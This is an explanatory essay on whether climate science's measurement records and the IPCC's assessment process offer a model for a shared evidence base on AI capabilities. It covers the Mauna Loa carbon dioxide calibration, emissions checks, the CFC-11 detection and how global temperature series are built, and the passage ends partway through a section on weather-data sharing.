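# Climate records and the IPCC as a model for shared evidence on AI

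## What a shared evidence base is, and why AI is compared with climate

A shared evidence base is a body of measurements and expert judgements that the parties to a dispute accept as a common starting point, even if they disagree about what to do. International climate policy has one. Governments argue over how fast to cut emissions and who should pay, but they largely use the same figures for carbon dioxide and temperature. Several independent groups openly measure both, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews the research every few years.

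Artificial intelligence (AI) has no shared evidence base as settled as the one for climate. An official who wants to know how capable the newest systems are, or how fast they are improving, has to piece together an answer from company announcements, nonprofit databases and university reports. This is why people have repeatedly proposed "an IPCC for AI".

AI is compared with climate partly because the effects of both cross borders. Greenhouse gases warm the whole planet wherever they come from, and an AI system built in one country can do good or harm in another. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) also pointed out that some dangers from AI may call for international action before they materialise, when evidence is thin. They warned that experts' wide disagreement about those dangers could grow and get in the way of joint action. An agreed account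 of the evidence would let governments argue from the same facts, even if they wanted different things.

### Measurement, assessment and negotiation

The phrase "an IPCC for AI" conflates three kinds of work. Measurement produces numbers by reading an instrument, counting something or running a test, using a method that others can look up. In assessment, experts judge what existing research supports, and with how much confidence, without doing new research. Negotiation is bargaining over what to do in response.

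In climate, different bodies do these jobs. Observatories, weather services and research groups keep observational records, which are long series of measurements of one quantity made by a documented method. The IPCC assesses the evidence. Governments then negotiate under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty behind the yearly climate conferences.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and it now has 195 member countries. According to its fact sheet *What is the IPCC?* (IPCC, 2024), hundreds of scientists volunteer as authors, thousands of other experts review the drafts, and government representatives take the main decisions in plenary sessions. Governments also approve the short summary of each report line by line, together with the authors. The reports set out options and their likely effects but do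 not tell policymakers which to choose. The IPCC states on an older page about its organisation that it does not conduct research or monitor climate data.

That division of labour matters a good deal for AI. The best-known carbon dioxide record, from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, was already thirty years old when the IPCC began work. The panel had long data series to assess and did not need anyone's permission to see them. The separation also limits the damage when one layer comes under pressure. A government that dislikes a sentence in an IPCC summary can contest the wording but cannot alter the readings, and a reader who distrusts the IPCC can consult the data directly.

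Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that assessment requires a fragile balance. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. Oweke warns that bodies that fail to hold that balance lose their authority.

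### What there is to measure in AI

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. During training, developers feed it enormous amounts of text, images or other material, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce its errors. General-purpose AI means models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change over time. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

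Discussions of AI progress often refer to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold.

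Training compute measures an input, the computing power used to train a model. For most of the past decade it was a fair guide to how capable the model would be, since the main way to improve a model was to train it with more computing power. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more of the recent gains have come from refining models after their initial training and from letting them compute for longer before they answer. A series that tracks only training compute can therefore miss part of the progress.

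The other quantity is the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Benchmarks exist for graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, repairing faults in software and much else. Each measures only how well a model does its own set of tasks. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models went from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a single year on SWE-bench Verified, a prominent coding benchmark. Once the best models all score near the top, researchers can no longer use the test to tell them apart, a problem called saturation. Someone then has to write a harder test, and its scores do not continue the old series, whereas a part per million of carbon dioxide means the same thing in 2026 as it did in 1958.

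Figures that track AI over time, including computing power, test scores, costs, revenue and use, are called trend data. No public authority is responsible for producing them worldwide. Epoch AI, which began in 2021, keeps a free database of more than 3,200 AI systems going back to 1950, and uses satellite images and building permits to track the construction of data centres. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) publishes the AI Index, a yearly compilation now in its ninth edition, with data from LinkedIn, the consultancy McKinsey and Epoch AI, among others. Some governments have started to take their own measurements. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models on software tasks that take a person an hour. The models' success rate was under 5% in late 2023 and had passed 40% by the time of UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

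These sources are less independent than they appear. When the AI Index takes a figure from Epoch AI, both are publishing the same estimate, so their agreement does not confirm it. Bengio and colleagues also took their chart of benchmark scores from Epoch AI.

All of them depend on the companies that build the models. Developers publish many of the benchmark scores, and Stanford HAI notes that independent testing does not always confirm what they report. The most capable systems are also the least transparent, as developers increasingly withhold the size of their models and training datasets. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, with large gaps on training data and computing resources, according to the responsible-AI chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.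 Some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, but it leaves outsiders to estimate quantities that developers could look up.

### What the 2023 proposals wanted to copy

Proposals for an intergovernmental panel on AI go back at least to 2018, but the idea was taken more seriously in 2023, after large language models had drawn the attention of governments around the world. In July of that year, Ho and ten colleagues from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind and OpenAI described four possible international institutions. One of them, a "Commission on Frontier AI", would convene experts to assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. The paper took the IPCC as a model, along with the equivalent body for biodiversity and the scientific panel that studies ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol.

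Ho and colleagues mainly wanted to borrow the IPCC's way of building agreement. They favoured members from many regions, a majority of scientists in the working groups, and a clear buffer between experts and policymakers. The Commission could adopt the IPCC's rule of informing policy without prescribing it. If legitimacy mattered most, it could also copy line-by-line approval by governments. These features belong almost entirely to the assessment layer. A separate governance organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor whether countries followed them, and a separate safety project would do technical research. Routinely publishing figures on AI progress was not the main task of any of the four bodies.

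A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 scientific papers, but Ho and colleagues noted that research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. Without a mature discipline like climate science behind it, they argued, an AI commission whose experts were nominated by governments would be more exposed to political interests. They suggested that the commission might stimulate research by organising conferences and publishing research agendas. But they doubted that a commission with broad political representation could build scientific consensus effectively, and thought that less formal advisory panels might keep up better with the technology.

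The better-known call came in October 2023, shortly before Bletchley Park in England hosted the first international AI safety summit. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. Suleyman and Schmidt (2023), in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, admired the IPCC for gathering science without doing primary research. They argued that if the new panel also did no research and proposed no policies, it would avoid the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role.

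They also wanted computer scientists to staff and lead it "rather than political appointees or diplomats". In the IPCC, by contrast, scientists write the reports but governments make up the Panel, and by endorsing a report they acknowledge the authority of its contents. A panel of scientists alone would avoid one source of pressure, but it would also lose the endorsement that makes it awkward for a government to dispute the findings later.

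The proposal was more ambitious about measurement than the comparison with the IPCC implies. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted the panel to establish which models exist, what their technical specifications are, and who is deploying them and where. No one could fully answer these questions from published research, because companies held much of the information privately. Eight days later the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a summary with five more signatories, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* that the panel would rely on agreed metrics, help to produce them where none existed, and develop new internationally recognised benchmarks. The IPCC has never had to do this kind of work for the climate record.

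The panel would have covered assessment and part of measurement, but not regulation. It would have depended on companies' goodwill for data, protecting their intellectual property to earn their trust and compiling public information where they still withheld data. That is a reasonable way to start, but it lets the companies decide how much the panel can see. Several of the signatories ran or had run such companies, so they knew better than most what was missing from the public record and had an interest in how anyone filled the gap.

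*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which records the discussions of an expert workshop, again considers the IPCC as a possible model. But participants thought that its need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates of risk, and they expected AI companies to push for the same. They also wanted institutions to collect incident reports and usage data and use them to trigger reviews, which would be part of the measurement layer.

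Two international assessments of AI now exist. The older is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit; its second edition came out in February 2026. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in 2025. According to UN News (2026), the panel has 40 experts and its role is scientific rather than regulatory.

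### Four questions about any figure

Climate scientists already had long records when the IPCC was set up, but AI is being assessed while measurement is still patchy. The quality of the figures available to assessors therefore matters a good deal. Four questions help to judge a figure in either field.

The raw data behind a published number may be in an open archive or in a company's internal logs, and the reader of a chart often cannot tell which. A developer knows how much computing power it used to train a model, but everyone else has to infer it unless the developer discloses it.

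Publishing a measurement method is of limited use if only one organisation has the access needed to apply it. An outside laboratory can rerun a public benchmark on a model that anyone can use, but not on one that a company keeps for its own staff.

Measurements of AI can also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported that, in one year, the programming tasks AI agents could reliably complete had grown from ones that would take a human under ten minutes to ones that would take about half an hour. Their report came out in February 2026 but covered only evidence from before December 2025. Governments can act at once on evidence that may be weak, or wait for firmer numbers that may describe systems nobody uses any more. Bengio and colleagues call this choice the evidence dilemma.

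The last question is who gains or loses by the figure. Oil producers have an interest in estimates of warming, and AI developers have one in nearly every number about their models. Developers do not always gain from a high score. The same company may report results from a coding test, where a high score attracts customers, and from a test of whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, where a high score brings demands for restrictions.

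## The carbon dioxide record, and how it checks what governments report

The carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa holds up under those four questions as well as almost any figure. Charles David Keeling, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, took the first reading on 29 March 1958 at a US weather station high on the volcano's slope. It was 313 parts per million (ppm), according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026). The average for 1959, the first full year, was about 316 ppm. The average for 2025 was about 427 ppm, and the UK's Met Office, in *Atmospheric carbon dioxide rise to remain too fast* (2026), expected 429.4 ppm for 2026.

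Keeling soon noticed that the carbon dioxide level peaks every May, falls while northern plants are growing and recovers after they die back in autumn. The whole cycle also rose slightly each year. Because of the seasonal swing, scientists compare whole years, or the same month in different years.

### Measuring carbon dioxide on a volcano

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began its own series at the site in 1974. *How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) describes NOAA's method in enough detail for another laboratory to copy it.

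Carbon dioxide is measured in parts per million (ppm), the number of carbon dioxide molecules in every million molecules of dry air. Drying the air matters because air that contains 413 ppm when dry contains only 400.6 ppm when water vapour makes up 3% of it. That difference equals about five years of the recent rise.

Keeling used an infrared gas analyser. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light, so the more of it a sample contains, the less light gets through. NOAA used the same principle until April 2019, when it switched to an instrument that bounces laser light between mirrors and times how fast the light fades. The air comes in from the top of a 38-metre tower, away from people and vehicles, and passes through a cold trap where the water vapour freezes out.

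Neither kind of analyser gives readings in ppm, so staff convert its output using reference gases, which are cylinders of dry air with a known carbon dioxide content. About every two weeks, they run five of these through the instrument to measure how its response varies from 350 to 430 ppm. In between, they run a single reference gas every hour to correct for drift. NOAA staff also measure two "target" cylinders as if their contents were unknown, then compare the results with the known values to check the calibration.

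Local air can also distort the readings, because during the day warm air flows up the mountain from forests that have been absorbing carbon dioxide. NOAA therefore flags the hours from 11 am to 7 pm, along with any hour in which the readings scatter by more than 0.30 ppm or jump by more than 0.25 ppm from the hour before. In 2014, only 3,323 of the 8,760 hours (38%) had no flag. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether so much filtering creates the trend. NOAA also publishes the flagged hours, with a code for the reason, so the sceptic can recalculate the trend using different rules.

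The reference gases are calibrated against a common scale kept by the World Meteorological Organization, which rests on 15 cylinders in NOAA's laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. Roughly every year and a half, staff work out the carbon dioxide concentration in each cylinder from basic physics. They measure the pressure and temperature of a known volume of air to find how much gas it contains, then freeze out the carbon dioxide and measure it the same way. Tans and Thoning put the accuracy of the scale at 0.10 ppm. NOAA uses the scale to calibrate thousands of other cylinders, many of which go to laboratories abroad. Without a common scale, a difference between readings in Hawaii and Tasmania might come from the cylinders rather than the air.

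### Why one mountain can stand for the globe

Carbon dioxide stays in the air long enough for the wind to spread it around the world. Mixing takes weeks within a hemisphere and about a year between hemispheres. Miles of bare lava surround the observatory, so the air that reaches it at night carries a blend of emissions from thousands of kilometres away, which is unusual. At a television tower in a Wisconsin forest, where scientists have also taken measurements, the carbon dioxide level near the ground rises sharply every evening when photosynthesis stops.

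Carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa are close to those in the rest of the world but don't match them exactly, because countries in the northern hemisphere burn most of the fossil fuel. NOAA calculates its global average from remote sites at sea level and leaves out high-altitude stations such as Mauna Loa. The global average for 2025 was 425.6 ppm, according to *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, a yearly account of where the world's carbon goes. That is within 0.4% of the Mauna Loa figure. Temperature varies far more from place to place, so no single station could track its global average.

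Scripps kept measuring after NOAA arrived. It uses its own calibration scale, a different analyser and different rules for selecting clean air, yet between 1974 and 2019 the two sets of monthly means differed by only 0.07 ppm on average. NOAA also fills glass flasks on the lava every week and analyses them in Boulder, and the results differ from the continuous readings by about 0.1 ppm. For May 2026 Scripps reported 432.0 ppm and NOAA 432.3 ppm, and both found a rise of 1.8 ppm in a year. Scripps runs 14 sampling stations around the world (Rock-Torcivia, *Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm*, 2026), and other countries have their own, including Australia's at Cape Grim in Tasmania.

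### Who pays for the record

The series has gaps, some of them caused by a lack of money. Budget cuts stopped the measurements for about three months in early 1964. In 2013 Ralph Keeling, who took over the Scripps programme from his father, appealed to the public for donations. The eruption of Mauna Loa in November 2022 also interrupted the work. Lava buried more than a mile of the access road, and both teams moved their measurements to nearby Maunakea. The following year, NOAA staff flew to Mauna Loa by helicopter and restarted the instruments there on solar power.

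The Trump administration's budget request for the 2026 fiscal year would have closed NOAA's research office. *Details on OAR Eliminations* (2025), from Senator Cantwell's office, listed the laboratories that would close, including the Global Monitoring Laboratory, which runs the Mauna Loa measurements. Congress instead kept the office in a law that President Trump signed in January 2026, and NOAA's overall funding stayed roughly flat, as Zhang reported in *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* (2026).

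The administration then made the same proposal for 2027. In April 2026 a separate pause in grant funding sent some of the laboratory's staff home until the money arrived on the 16th, according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing*. A House committee voted to keep the research office but cut its funding by 2%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026). Gerard reports in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* (2026) that the Senate committee's draft also rejected the closure. Neither committee's plan is law yet, and the government's stopgap funding runs out on 11 December 2026.

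Closing the Boulder laboratory would harm more than one station's record, because other countries' measurements depend on its reference gases. Mongabay's *Trump's budget would end 7 decades of climate data collection* (2025) repeated Ralph Keeling's description of NOAA's work as "the backbone of the global effort to track greenhouse gases". Scripps has its own calibration scale and several countries have stations, so the global trend could still be measured. But the carbon dioxide record is less independent of governments than its many cross-checks suggest, since one legislature, the US Congress, pays for the calibration that most of the other measurements use.

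### What governments report

Governments calculate their national emissions rather than measuring the gas leaving every chimney and exhaust pipe. They follow guidelines that the IPCC published in 2006 and refined in 2019, and submit the resulting inventory under the UN climate convention.

In the basic method, a government multiplies an amount of activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by an emission factor, which is the amount of gas that each unit releases. The IPCC's default values for ordinary bituminous coal work out at about 2.44 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coal, so a country that burns 100 million tonnes would report about 244 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Countries with better data can use factors measured on their own fuels and, for some sources, detailed models or direct measurements.

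Companies supply much of the activity data. Expert teams review the inventories, but they mainly check that a government has followed the guidelines and that its figures are consistent. They do not sample the air or measure how much coal was burned, so an error in the fuel statistics can go undetected even when everyone follows the rules.

### Checking the total against the air

Scientists can check the sum of all these reports against the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The atmosphere contains about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of dry air, a mole being a unit for counting molecules. One part per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide is therefore 1.77 × 10¹⁴ moles, which at 12 grams of carbon per mole contains about 2.12 billion tonnes of carbon. A carbon dioxide molecule weighs 44/12 times as much as its carbon atom, so 1 ppm is about 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

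In 2025 the global carbon dioxide level rose by 2.06 ppm, which is 4.4 billion tonnes of carbon (16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide). *Global Carbon Budget 2026* estimates that people emitted 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon that year, with 10.5 billion from fossil fuels and cement and 1.2 billion from deforestation and other changes in land use. About 38% of the total stayed in the air, so something must have absorbed the other 7.3 billion tonnes.

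Researchers estimate what the ocean took up from models and from measurements of carbon dioxide in surface water, and they use models of vegetation for the land. They do not obtain either figure by subtracting the rise in the air from reported emissions, which would make the accounts balance automatically. What remains after adding everything up, called the budget imbalance, is therefore a real test:

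emissions = rise in the air + ocean uptake + land uptake + imbalance

The table compares 2025 with 2024. The 2024 figures come from *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), and rounding accounts for the small discrepancy in that column.

| Billion tonnes of carbon | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| Rise in the air | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| Ocean uptake | 3.4 | 3.2 |
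| Land uptake | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Imbalance | −1.7 | 0.5 |

Emissions hardly changed between the two years, but the annual rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide fell by almost half, mainly because El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, had weakened the land's uptake in 2023 and 2024. Anyone who checked government reports against the 2024 rise alone would have suspected a huge unreported source. Averaging over longer periods smooths out these swings. Between 2015 and 2024, 50% of emissions stayed in the air, while the ocean took up 29% and the land 21%.

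The published error margins show how large a false report would have to be to show up in the global total. For 2025 they are ±0.2 billion tonnes of carbon for the increase in the atmosphere, ±0.7 for the ocean and ±0.9 for the land. If those errors are independent, they combine to about ±1.2 billion tonnes, a tenth of world emissions. Decades of underreporting would be easier to detect because the yearly swings would average out. It would also push the imbalance below zero, but the average since 1959 is +0.6 billion tonnes. The long record shows no sign of a large hidden source, although an error in the estimates of ocean or land uptake could mask one.

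The carbon dioxide record can't detect small changes in emissions. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects a 0.4% fall in fossil emissions this year, which would change the level in the air by about 0.02 ppm, less than the ±0.1 ppm margin on the yearly rise. Researchers will have to use energy statistics to learn whether fossil emissions really fall in 2026. Emissions estimates are also revised. The latest budget raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, largely because new research found that cement reabsorbs less of the gas than researchers had thought, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026).

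### Coal, methane and a banned gas

Official statistics can miss a large amount of coal use. In 2015 China's National Bureau of Statistics raised its figures for past coal use by as much as 17% in some years, after an economic census found coal that earlier surveys had missed, much of it burned by smaller companies. The correction for 2012 was about 600 million tonnes. Early calculations put the extra emissions at almost a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, as Chris Buckley reported in The New York Times's *China Burns Much More Coal Than Reported, Complicating Climate Talks* (2015).

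That is a vast amount for any country, but it would add only 0.13 ppm a year even if all of it stayed in the air, so nobody could have found it at Mauna Loa. The government that published the original figures also corrected them, and it might never have done so if the census had been less thorough.

The emission factors were uncertain too. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2015), in *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production in China*, analysed 602 coal samples from the country's 100 largest mining areas. They found that a tonne of Chinese coal released on average 40% less carbon dioxide than the IPCC's default values implied. They also assumed that China burned more coal than its statistics then showed, but their estimate of its 2013 emissions was still 14% below earlier inventories. The errors in emissions per tonne and in the amount of coal burned partly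 cancelled out, and a check on the global total could not have separated them.

Researchers measured methane much closer to its source. Methane is the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas when it leaks. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated leaks from the oil and gas industry largely by counting equipment and multiplying by typical leak rates. In *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018) used measurements of whole facilities, including more than 400 well pads in six production basins, and scaled them up to the whole country. They compared the result with aircraft surveys of areas that produced about 30% of US gas. These surveys measure how much more methane the wind carries out of an area than into it.

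The two methods agreed well. Alvarez and colleagues put the industry's methane emissions at 13 million tonnes in 2015, give or take 2 million, which was about 60% above the official inventory and equal to 2.3% of gas production. They thought the inventory probably missed leaks during abnormal operation, such as when a tank hatch is stuck open. A few such sites can release much of a region's methane, and typical leak rates are a poor guide to their emissions. Distant stations could not have separated the industry's methane from that of cattle, landfills and wetlands. Researchers had to measure from planes and vans near the wells, and they needed the operators' cooperation for some of the facility studies.

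The clearest success involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Because it destroys ozone, a treaty called the Montreal Protocol required every country to stop producing it by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. But in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found from air samples at remote stations that the gas's concentration was falling about half as fast after 2012 as it had in the decade before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could have explained up to half of that increase. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 had also begun to arrive together with other industrial gases, in a pattern that suggested a source in eastern Asia.

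Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) narrowed down the location in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, along with weather models, to trace where the polluted air had been. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. They couldn't tell where the rest came from because few stations were close enough to other possible sources.

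Chinese authorities inspected foam factories and shut down illegal production. Montzka and colleagues' follow-up paper, *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* (2021), found that emissions had dropped by 18,000 tonnes in one year, back to about their 2008–2012 level. Air samples had revealed a breach that no country had reported, and later samples confirmed that it had largely stopped. Still, the first paper came out about six years after the increase began.

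CFC-11 emissions were easier to check than carbon dioxide emissions because CFC-11 has no natural sources and scientists know fairly well how quickly it breaks down. Carbon dioxide moves between the air, the sea and plants in such large quantities that an error in one country's report can be impossible to detect. Still, all the countries' reports have to add up to a total consistent with measurements of the air, which anyone with a calibrated instrument can take without asking an emitter. Governments can understate their emissions, but they do not control the measurements that others compare their reports with. The computing power that AI companies use does not accumulate anywhere that outsiders could measure it in the same way.

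## Global temperature records, and how their data came to be open

Researchers measure the global temperature by combining readings from thousands of weather stations, ships and buoys, most of which were set up to forecast the weather rather than to track the climate. National weather services own much of the data. Researchers must decide how to correct and combine the readings, and for many years outsiders struggled to get everything they needed to check those decisions.

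Four groups produce the best-known records of global surface temperature. The UK's Met Office and the Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia together produce HadCRUT, NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies produces GISTEMP, and NOAA produces NOAAGlobalTemp. Berkeley Earth, a Californian nonprofit, started its own record around 2010 to check the other three.

### Why researchers average anomalies

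A simple average of thermometer readings depends heavily on where the thermometers are. Suppose a valley station averages 20°C in July over a reference period and a nearby mountain station averages 8°C. In one warm July they record 21.5°C and 9.5°C, an average of 15.5°C. If the mountain station then closes, the average jumps to 21.5°C even though the weather has not changed.

Researchers therefore convert each reading into a temperature anomaly, the difference between the measured temperature and the average for the same place and season over a reference period. Both stations in the example have an anomaly of +1.5°C, so the average stays at +1.5°C when one of them closes. NOAA's *Background Information* explains the agency's method with a similar example of a valley and a mountain.

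Anomalies are also similar over long distances. A month that is colder than normal in one town is usually colder than normal several hundred kilometres away, even if the two places have very different climates. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) put the planet's actual average temperature in 2025 at 15.08°C, with a margin of about half a degree, but its margin on the anomaly was only 0.13°C.

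The groups use different reference periods. HadCRUT uses 1961–1990, GISTEMP uses 1951–1980, and NOAA compares its global averages with the whole twentieth century. Changing the period moves the entire curve up or down without changing its shape. A reader who compares published figures without checking the period can mistake that shift for a disagreement between the records.

### Correcting for moved stations and changed instruments

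Weather stations move, their instruments wear out and towns grow around them. Researchers correct the measurements for such changes in instrument, site or method, a process called homogenisation. They usually do this by comparing a station with its neighbours. Weather affects them all, so subtracting one station's series from another's largely cancels it out and leaves any change that affected only one station.

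In this invented example, a station moves from a town to a cooler airfield at the end of 1990. The figures are anomalies in °C.

| Year | Station | Average of neighbours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| 1989 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1990 | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| 1991 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| 1992 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 1993 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |

The station's own readings vary too much for the move to be obvious. The difference from its neighbours averages zero before the move and −0.8°C after it, so a researcher can lower the earlier readings by 0.8°C to match the new site. Real records are longer and noisier, and a small step can go unnoticed. Linking an old AI benchmark to its harder replacement poses a similar problem.

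NOAA finds such steps with an automated algorithm. NASA starts with NOAA's corrected station records, uses satellite images of night-time lights to identify urban stations, and adjusts their trends to match those of nearby rural stations. It drops urban stations that have no rural neighbours (Lenssen 2020, *Global surface temperature data*). CRU mostly relies on corrections that national weather services have already made to their own data.

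Measurements at sea need different corrections. Sailors used to haul up water in buckets, and it cooled on the way, so early readings were too low. Later ships measured water in the engine room, which often made readings too high. HadCRUT's researchers model the heat lost from the buckets and compare later ship readings with those from buoys and oceanographic instruments.

Adjustments attract suspicion because they can change a trend. In *Understanding adjustments to temperature data*, Hausfather (2015) reports that they have a large effect in the United States but only a modest one on global land temperatures. Many volunteer observers in the US switched their daily reading from the afternoon to the morning, which made the later record look too cool. Over land and sea together, the corrections reduce the recorded warming since the nineteenth century rather than exaggerate it, mainly because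 they raise the old bucket readings.

### From scattered readings to one figure

HadCRUT's makers divide the globe into boxes of 5° latitude by 5° longitude and average the anomalies in each. This stops Europe's many stations from swamping Africa's few. Where a box contains both land and sea, they weight each by its share of the area. They then average the boxes:

global anomaly = sum of (box area × box anomaly) ÷ sum of box areas

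The boxes get narrower towards the poles, so one at 60° north counts about half as much as one on the equator.

Some boxes have no readings, especially in the Arctic and Antarctic. Leaving them out of the average still amounts to assuming that they are warming at the same rate as the rest, but the Arctic is warming much faster. Kevin Cowtan, a crystallographer, and Robert Way, then a doctoral student, filled the gaps in an earlier version of HadCRUT and found in 2014 that it had underestimated recent warming. Neither belonged to the teams that made the major series, but they could work from published data.

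HadCRUT's team later adopted a similar remedy. *An Updated Assessment of Near-Surface Temperature Change From 1850* (Morice, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) describes a fifth version that estimates missing boxes from nearby ones, giving less weight to those further away. It leaves a box empty if the readings are too distant. GISTEMP uses stations up to 1,200 km away, and Berkeley Earth uses a statistical method related to HadCRUT's.

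NOAA now fills gaps in its temperature map with neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported in *NOAAGlobalTemp version 6* that the network for land and the Arctic Ocean did better than the previous method, particularly where stations were sparse. They trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. This probably makes NOAA's map more accurate, but also makes the series less independent of ERA5, which people often use to check it.

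Each group also estimates its errors. Morice and colleagues published 200 versions of HadCRUT5, each using a slightly different but plausible set of corrections, so anyone can calculate a trend in every version and see how much it varies. NASA's group takes a complete reconstruction of the weather, removes the places that had no stations in a given decade, and measures how far the global average changes. Neither test can expose a mistake built into the group's basic method, so a second group with a different method is valuable.

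### How closely the series agree

*State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) compared eight series for 2025, including the four surface records described here. Hausfather has worked on Berkeley Earth's record. The table gives the warming above the 1850–1900 average, which stands in for the climate before industrialisation. The second column uses the same estimate of that baseline for every series.

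| Series | Warming as reported (°C) | With common baseline (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT5 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| GISTEMP | 1.39 | 1.45 |
| NOAAGlobalTemp | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Berkeley Earth | 1.44 | 1.44 |

The eight series range from 1.33°C to 1.53°C. Using the common baseline narrows the range to 1.39–1.47°C, so most of the disagreement is about the nineteenth century, when there were few thermometers, rather than recent years.

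WMO's average gives the same impression. WMO takes each series' anomaly relative to 1981–2010 and adds 0.69°C, the IPCC's estimate of the warming before then. The margin of error is 0.12°C for that estimate and 0.13°C for the final figure of 1.44°C. If the errors are independent, the differences between the series contribute only about 0.05°C to the final margin (the square root of 0.13² − 0.12²).

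A difference of a few hundredths of a degree can still change which year is reported as the warmest. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) put January to September 2026 at about 1.47°C above 1850–1900. In a November update, Hausfather gave 2026 a 97% chance of being the warmest year on record in Berkeley Earth's series, but less than 20% in ERA5. The groups will probably announce different rankings in January but almost the same temperature for the year.

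The close agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the groups share data. NASA and NOAA use the same collections of land and sea readings. HadCRUT and Berkeley Earth use the Met Office's corrected sea temperatures, although not always the same version. Both the Met Office's and NOAA's sea temperatures are based largely on one international archive of ship reports. The four records are therefore not four independent checks on temperatures over the ocean, which covers about 70% of the planet.

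The figures for past years also change. NOAA recalculates its whole series back to 1850 every month, using the latest data and methods (NOAA, 2026). Anyone who quotes a value therefore needs to record which version it came from.

### When weather data was for sale

For most of the twentieth century, weather services exchanged readings freely because they needed readings from upwind to forecast the weather. By the early 1990s several European services were selling data and forecasts, and they worried that private companies would get the same data free through another country and undercut them. The United States, which gave its own data away, opposed restrictions on sharing.

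WMO's members reached a compromise in 1995, Resolution 40. It required free and unrestricted exchange of "essential" data. Countries could attach conditions to the commercial re-export of "additional" data, but were to give researchers and teachers free access to it for non-commercial work. A university could therefore use a station record, but the resolution did not make clear whether the university could also publish it.

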